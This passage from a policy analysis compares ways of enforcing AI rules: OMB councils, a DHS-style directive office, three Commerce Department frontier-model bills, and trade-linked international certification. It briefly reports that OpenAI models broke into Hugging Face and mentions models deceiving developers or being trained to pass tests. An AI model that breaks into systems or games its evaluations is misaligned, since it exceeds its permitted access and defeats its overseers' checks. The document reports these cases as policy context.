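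| CAISI | AI developers | None | None | Tests by agreement | Export controls held by another office | The Commerce Secretary | OpenAI limited a launch on request |
| EU AI Office | Model developers | None | Yes | Documents, can evaluate models | Fines, through the Commission | EU law and the Commission | Developers handed over documents |
| European Commission | Member states that must appoint AI regulators | Very limited | Through the courts | States' notifications | Fines, after years in court | EU Court of Justice | Contact points for 8 of 27 states by March 2026 |
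| European Data Protection Board | National privacy regulators | None | Binding decisions in disputes | Other regulators review drafts | Court action | EU law | Ireland raised WhatsApp's fine |
| Network of AI institutes | Government institutes | None | None | Joint tests | None | Members' consent | Agreement on some testing methods |
| Financial Action Task Force | Countries | None | None | Reviews by foreign experts | Public lists | Banks, investors, governments | Monaco made reforms and left the grey list |

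### Three explanations

Results in the table are closer to the worst for OMB's AI rules and closer to the best for Homeland Security's cybersecurity orders, roughly the reverse of what we would expect if control of money decided compliance. OMB's rules are the hardest case to reconcile with that explanation. A defender of budget authority could reply that OMB never used its money against an agency, so the case only tests an unused power. That objection is fair, but the DNI's power to withhold funds seems to have gone just as unused, and anyone designing a new body has to plan for how officials are likely to behave.

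Control over funding has worked better for stopping activities than for ensuring they are done well. The Department of Homeland Security's intelligence office limited its work on domestic terrorism because it couldn't spend national intelligence funds on that work. A coordinator can refuse to pay for an activity without knowing much about it, but it has to examine an agency's test of a model to find out whether the agency tested carefully.

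Outside verification explains the results better. Homeland Security got its best results on flaws it could scan for, and OMB got poor results when it relied on agencies' own entries. But the 2024 cloud security directive is a serious problem for this explanation, because agencies had tools to check their settings and most still missed the deadline. Better checking alone seems unlikely to have fixed that.

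Backing from a superior or a market fits more of the cases than any other explanation. Resistance to the revised intelligence order faded after President Bush intervened, OpenAI held back a model after the Commerce Secretary had forced a competitor's off the market, and countries reform partly because banks read the Financial Action Task Force's lists. Homeland Security's 2015 scanning directive fits less well, because agencies fixed most of their critical flaws on time despite facing little threat of penalties. They probably did so because the repairs were cheap, the scans were regular and no agency wants to be hacked.

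This explanation is also a bit too flexible. Almost every organisation has some superior or customer, so an analyst can easily find a backer after a success, or decide after a failure that the backer wasn't serious. A fair test would require naming the backer in advance and predicting what it would do.

Differences in the cost of complying may explain why some of these results differ. Regular checking may be enough to get a cheap repair done, while a company that has to delay a valuable product probably needs to believe that someone powerful will act. The replacement of old network devices doesn't fit this explanation neatly, since it was expensive and agencies reported finishing it without facing a real threat, though nearly two years late.

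None of this is strong evidence. There are only eleven bodies, and they aren't independent, because the DNI inherited the DCI's job and OMB backs several of the others. Their tasks also differ greatly. An agency can install an update in an afternoon, while a country may need years to train prosecutors. The last column of the table mixes a repair rate with a single fine and a single delayed launch, which can't sensibly be put on one scale.

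Legislatures often strengthen a coordinator after something has gone wrong, as Congress did in 2004. Strong powers could therefore coincide with poor compliance even if they improve it.

A government could get better evidence fairly cheaply. CISA could randomly select half of the roughly 100 civilian agencies it oversees and tell them to expect inspections under a new directive. It would accept written reports from the other half for a year, then inspect all the agencies. With about 50 agencies in each group, the experiment would probably detect a 30-percentage-point difference in compliance rates but would usually miss a 10-point difference.

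### An interagency council under OMB

In the simplest design for AI, which is close to what civilian agencies already have, OMB writes the baseline and a council of chief AI officers can only advise. Each agency checks its own systems and can waive a required practice.

If an agency keeps using a system that breaks the rules, OMB could restrict its technology funds, but OMB or the President can decide not to act. An agency can also appear to comply by counting a poor test as meeting the requirement, or by calling a system a pilot when staff already rely on it.

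A stronger council might have members review each other's high-impact systems. This would help if the reviewers were good, but a chief AI officer may avoid criticising another agency's waiver because they might need a favour from that agency later. Inspectors general have less reason to trade favours.

One advantage of this design is that it needs no new regulator. In its legislative framework earlier in 2026, the White House told Congress to "not create any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI", according to *A view from DC*, a column from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The White House preferred existing agencies and industry-led standards. The council could also get a firmer legal basis. An April 2026 bill has parts on federal AI standards and on AI leadership in agencies (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), but it remains a proposal. The current rules rest mainly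 on a memorandum that the next administration can replace.

### An AI office with power to issue directives

No major bill seems to copy the 2014 cybersecurity law for AI. The nearest is a bipartisan bill from July 2026 that would let Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems it considers capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. Its sponsors cited the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face. Neither chamber appears to have passed it. The bill is also poorly suited to enforcing a baseline, because most breaches, such as using an untested hiring tool, are far from catastrophic.

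An office modelled on the 2014 law would do more routine work. It could order every civilian agency to test its high-impact AI by a certain date. It could also test public systems itself, but for internal systems it would need access or have to rely on reports. Like the 2014 law, the arrangement would give the office no authority over national security systems or private developers and no penalty of its own. If an agency missed a deadline, the office could only ask for a plan and complain to OMB.

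The President or the office's own department could stop a directive before it went out. OMB could also undermine one by writing a weaker policy for the office to carry out.

An agency could falsely report that it had tested an internal system that the office never sees. Surprise inspections of a small sample would make this riskier. Requiring agencies to keep the raw test results would also help, because inventing thousands of plausible model answers is much harder than falsely stating that a test was completed.

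This design suits agencies better than the council does, but it would probably need to start small, given how few expert assessments Homeland Security managed to complete.

### A regulator in the Commerce Department

Three proposals in Congress would regulate frontier model developers through the Commerce Department. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them as of December 4, 2026.

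| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | July version in committee, revised version released | New Senate bill | Discussion draft |
| Sponsors | Rep. Trahan (Democrat) for the revised version | Sen. Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Two House Democrats and one Republican |
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
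| Main power over a release | Can block dangerous models | Developer needs approval first | Secretary can block unacceptably dangerous models |
| Effect on stronger state laws | Leaves them in place | Leaves them in place | Leaves them in place |

None of these proposals is law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed the July version of the FRONTIER Act as still with the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. Unpassed bills lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors of the FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts will almost certainly have to reintroduce them. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act have not introduced it yet.

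The July FRONTIER text is the most detailed. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later modifications, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). That is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers by size. A "large" developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. For a "very large" developer, the figures are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending.

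A large developer must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and hire an outside auditor every year to check that it did. It chooses its own risk thresholds, subject to the regulator's minimum requirements for plans. A developer could therefore satisfy the auditor by writing an easy plan and following it.

For very large developers, a licensed verification organisation also has to judge whether the plan is good enough. The bill's test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. Two honest evaluators could easily disagree about the same model. A company with a very capable model but only $3 billion in revenue would be exempt from this assessment.

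The regulator may raise the thresholds but not lower them. This could become a serious gap, because developers keep finding ways to reach a given level of capability with less computing power. A model that takes 2 × 10^26 operations to train today might take half that or less in a year or two, and would then fall outside the law without being any safer.

The bill gives evaluators a good reason to be careful. The regulator must revoke an evaluator's licence if a model it verified turns out to lack acceptable risk management, unless the evaluator warned about the problem and the developer ignored the advice. But there are only about five frontier developers, so an evaluator that offends one could lose a fifth of its possible clients. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the bill requires evaluators to be independent of the AI industry and asks GAO to report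 each year on whether they still are.

The Commerce Secretary could also issue emergency orders to suspend or restrict a model, even inside the company that built it, according to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, another LessWrong post. The Secretary would appoint the regulator, an under secretary, so the Secretary or the President could probably overrule the regulator easily. Courts could review the regulator's rules, which have to go through public notice and comment.

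The MONITOR Act puts the burden on the developer, which can't release an advanced model without approval. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. A developer could still comply on paper by finding a lenient verification organisation, or by getting approval for one version and releasing a slightly different one. The regulator would need a way to compare the approved version with the released one.

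The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. Government evaluators would test models against government standards before a company used them, even internally. The regulator could also limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities. Developers would be liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) adds civil penalties. Government testing would make it harder for a company to comply only on paper, but the company could still train a model to do well on the tests without making it safer outside them.

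All three depend on whether the government can pay enough good people. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes this point about a different proposal, in which CAISI must test every frontier model but can't block any of them. If CAISI misses a deadline, the developer can release the model anyway, so the testing requirement is only effective for models CAISI can test in time.

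Suppose five developers each release six models a year, and CAISI has one team that needs three weeks per model. It can test about 17 of the 30, so if developers can release a model once a review deadline passes, the other 13 go out untested. Under licensing, those 13 would have to wait for approval. Underfunding the regulator would then mostly hurt developers instead of leaving the public exposed, so developers would have a strong reason to lobby for the regulator's budget. They would also have a reason to lobby for quicker and easier tests.

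The executive branch may act before Congress does. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House group called the SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors.

### International certification tied to trade

In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. A country would pass if its own regulator made developers meet international standards. Member countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could stop selling specialised chips to those countries. The proposed organization, which no treaty has set up, borrows from the Financial Action Task Force and from the international bodies for aviation and shipping.

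The organisation would check governments, and each government would check its developers. The organisation wouldn't have to inspect every laboratory, and a country that wouldn't let foreign inspectors into its AI companies might still let them interview its regulator. After a serious failure, the country would lose its certificate, and the other members would have to apply the trade restrictions. Any large member could undermine the decision by continuing to trade.

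A government could comply on paper by copying a good law and assigning its enforcement to an office with three employees. Reviewers would have to ask for actual cases, such as a model whose release the regulator delayed or a test it made a developer repeat.

The import ban has become harder to apply since 2023 because AI is now part of so much ordinary work. A customs officer cannot tell whether an engineer used an uncertified country's model to design a door hinge. A ban on all goods made using AI could stop most trade with that country, and other governments would be very reluctant to enforce it. A ban on the AI services themselves would be much more credible. Export controls on chips are also more practical because customs can identify a chip, but they have little effect on a country that makes its own chips.

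The plan would work best on a medium-sized country that wants to sell AI services abroad and buys its chips from members. Like the grey list, it would be weak against the United States and China, which could refuse to join or threaten anyone who enforced the rules against them.

### One skipped test under each design

Suppose a benefits agency is late launching a model that picks claims for fraud investigation, so it skips the required test. Suppose also a developer skips a test of whether its newest model can break into computer networks.

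Under the council, probably nobody outside the agency finds out before launch. The agency might leave a blank in its yearly inventory, or an inspector general might ask about the system a year or more later. OMB could then act, but has no deadline. The developer isn't covered, though an agency buying its model could ask for test results.

An office with directive authority might catch the agency's skipped test sooner. If the fraud model runs on an internal network, the office would learn of the omission only through an honest report or an inspection. It could then set a deadline, perhaps 30 days, and tell OMB if the agency missed it. If the system were a public chatbot, the office could test it within days of launch without knowing what the agency had done beforehand. The office would have no power over the developer.

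The Commerce bills apply to developers and would not cover the agency. Under the July FRONTIER text, the auditor might discover the developer's skipped test, but only at the next yearly audit. A developer must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, but the bill defines these as events such as stolen model weights, loss of control or a model deceiving its developer, and does not list skipped tests. An employee who knew about the skipped test would have no official channel for reporting it, according to *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. The revised version may have changed some of this.

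Under the July text, the developer could also avoid the test by removing it from its plan, releasing the model and publishing its reasons up to 30 days after the change. This wouldn't work if the regulator's minimum requirements were specific enough to include that test. Commerce could step in immediately only if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, which would be hard to show without the test.

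The MONITOR Act's approval process should catch the developer before release, as long as it requires that test. Under the SAFE AI Act, an evaluator inside the company might notice the skipped test the same day, and the Secretary could block the model. But most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law. If it became law in March 2027, a developer could skip the test until September 2028 unless the danger was serious enough for an emergency order.

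Under international certification, if a developer skips one test, its national regulator has to find out and act. The international organisation would notice only if its reviewers later saw that the regulator kept missing such cases, which could take years. An agency's own fraud model would probably fall outside the scheme, which deals with civilian AI in trade.

### Political misuse and single points of failure

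A regulator that can block a model could do so for bad reasons. An administration could delay a model from a company whose chief executive had criticised the President, or review a friendly company's model out of turn. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reports that Protect Democracy's lawsuit over the secret testing framework raises this kind of concern, though it doesn't show that any favouritism took place.

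CAISI has also become less independent. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that the centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, was recently asked to report informally to a White House office. It has no permanent leader, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). Any of the Commerce bills could give more power to a department whose AI centre has already lost some of its independence.

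Some supporters of regulation therefore want a limited central role. Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act is Congress's best*, from the Foundation for American Innovation's newsletter, supports the July bill because private specialists would do most of the assessment and Commerce would intervene only if there were an imminent catastrophic risk. Specialists can also change their methods faster than Congress can change a law.

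The case for central control starts from distrust of the companies. In September 2026 ARI (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and the conservative Institute for Family Studies, asked the Senate to let the government set binding standards and require independent audits. They argued that voluntary disclosure lets companies decide how much to reveal. The Federation of American Scientists makes a similar complaint in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), that safety claims still rest on evaluations that companies run themselves or buy from vendors they choose.

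Companies also try to shape the law. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that a draft bill Anthropic was circulating would arguably make it legally harder than it is now to stop a dangerous release. So a weak central body can serve a company's interests as well as protect against a president's. The June export letter to Anthropic showed that the government can already take a model off the market with little explanation. Voting down a regulator wouldn't remove that power, but a good law could at least require the Secretary to publish reasons, give the developer a quick appeal and treat its competitors the same way.

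Private evaluators give only limited protection against a single point of failure. If there are ten licensed evaluators and each developer picks one, each model gets only one assessment, from an organisation the developer chose. A second independent check would help much more. Suppose each checker misses a dangerous fault 20% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, both miss it only 4% of the time. But checkers that use the same test are likely to make the same mistake, so the second check adds very little, which is a drawback of the common testing methods that the institutes' network is developing.

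The Institute for Security and Technology thinks that because there are so few frontier developers, government assessment could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. The government could reasonably test the most capable models and have a private evaluator, assigned by lot rather than chosen by the developer, repeat some of the work with its own methods. This would cost more and delay some releases, and the two evaluators might disagree about a safe model.

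State laws are another backup, since a state could still act if the federal regulator was lenient with a developer. The July FRONTIER Act would have overridden some of them. LawAI, a legal research group, had criticised an earlier draft for this and wanted somewhat stronger federal powers with less effect on the states. The December proposals are closer to that. Keeping state laws would mean that developers have to follow several sets of rules, and states can misuse their power too. But a governor who punished a company for political reasons could usually affect only its business in that state, while a Commerce Secretary with a licensing power could keep its next model off the market nationwide.
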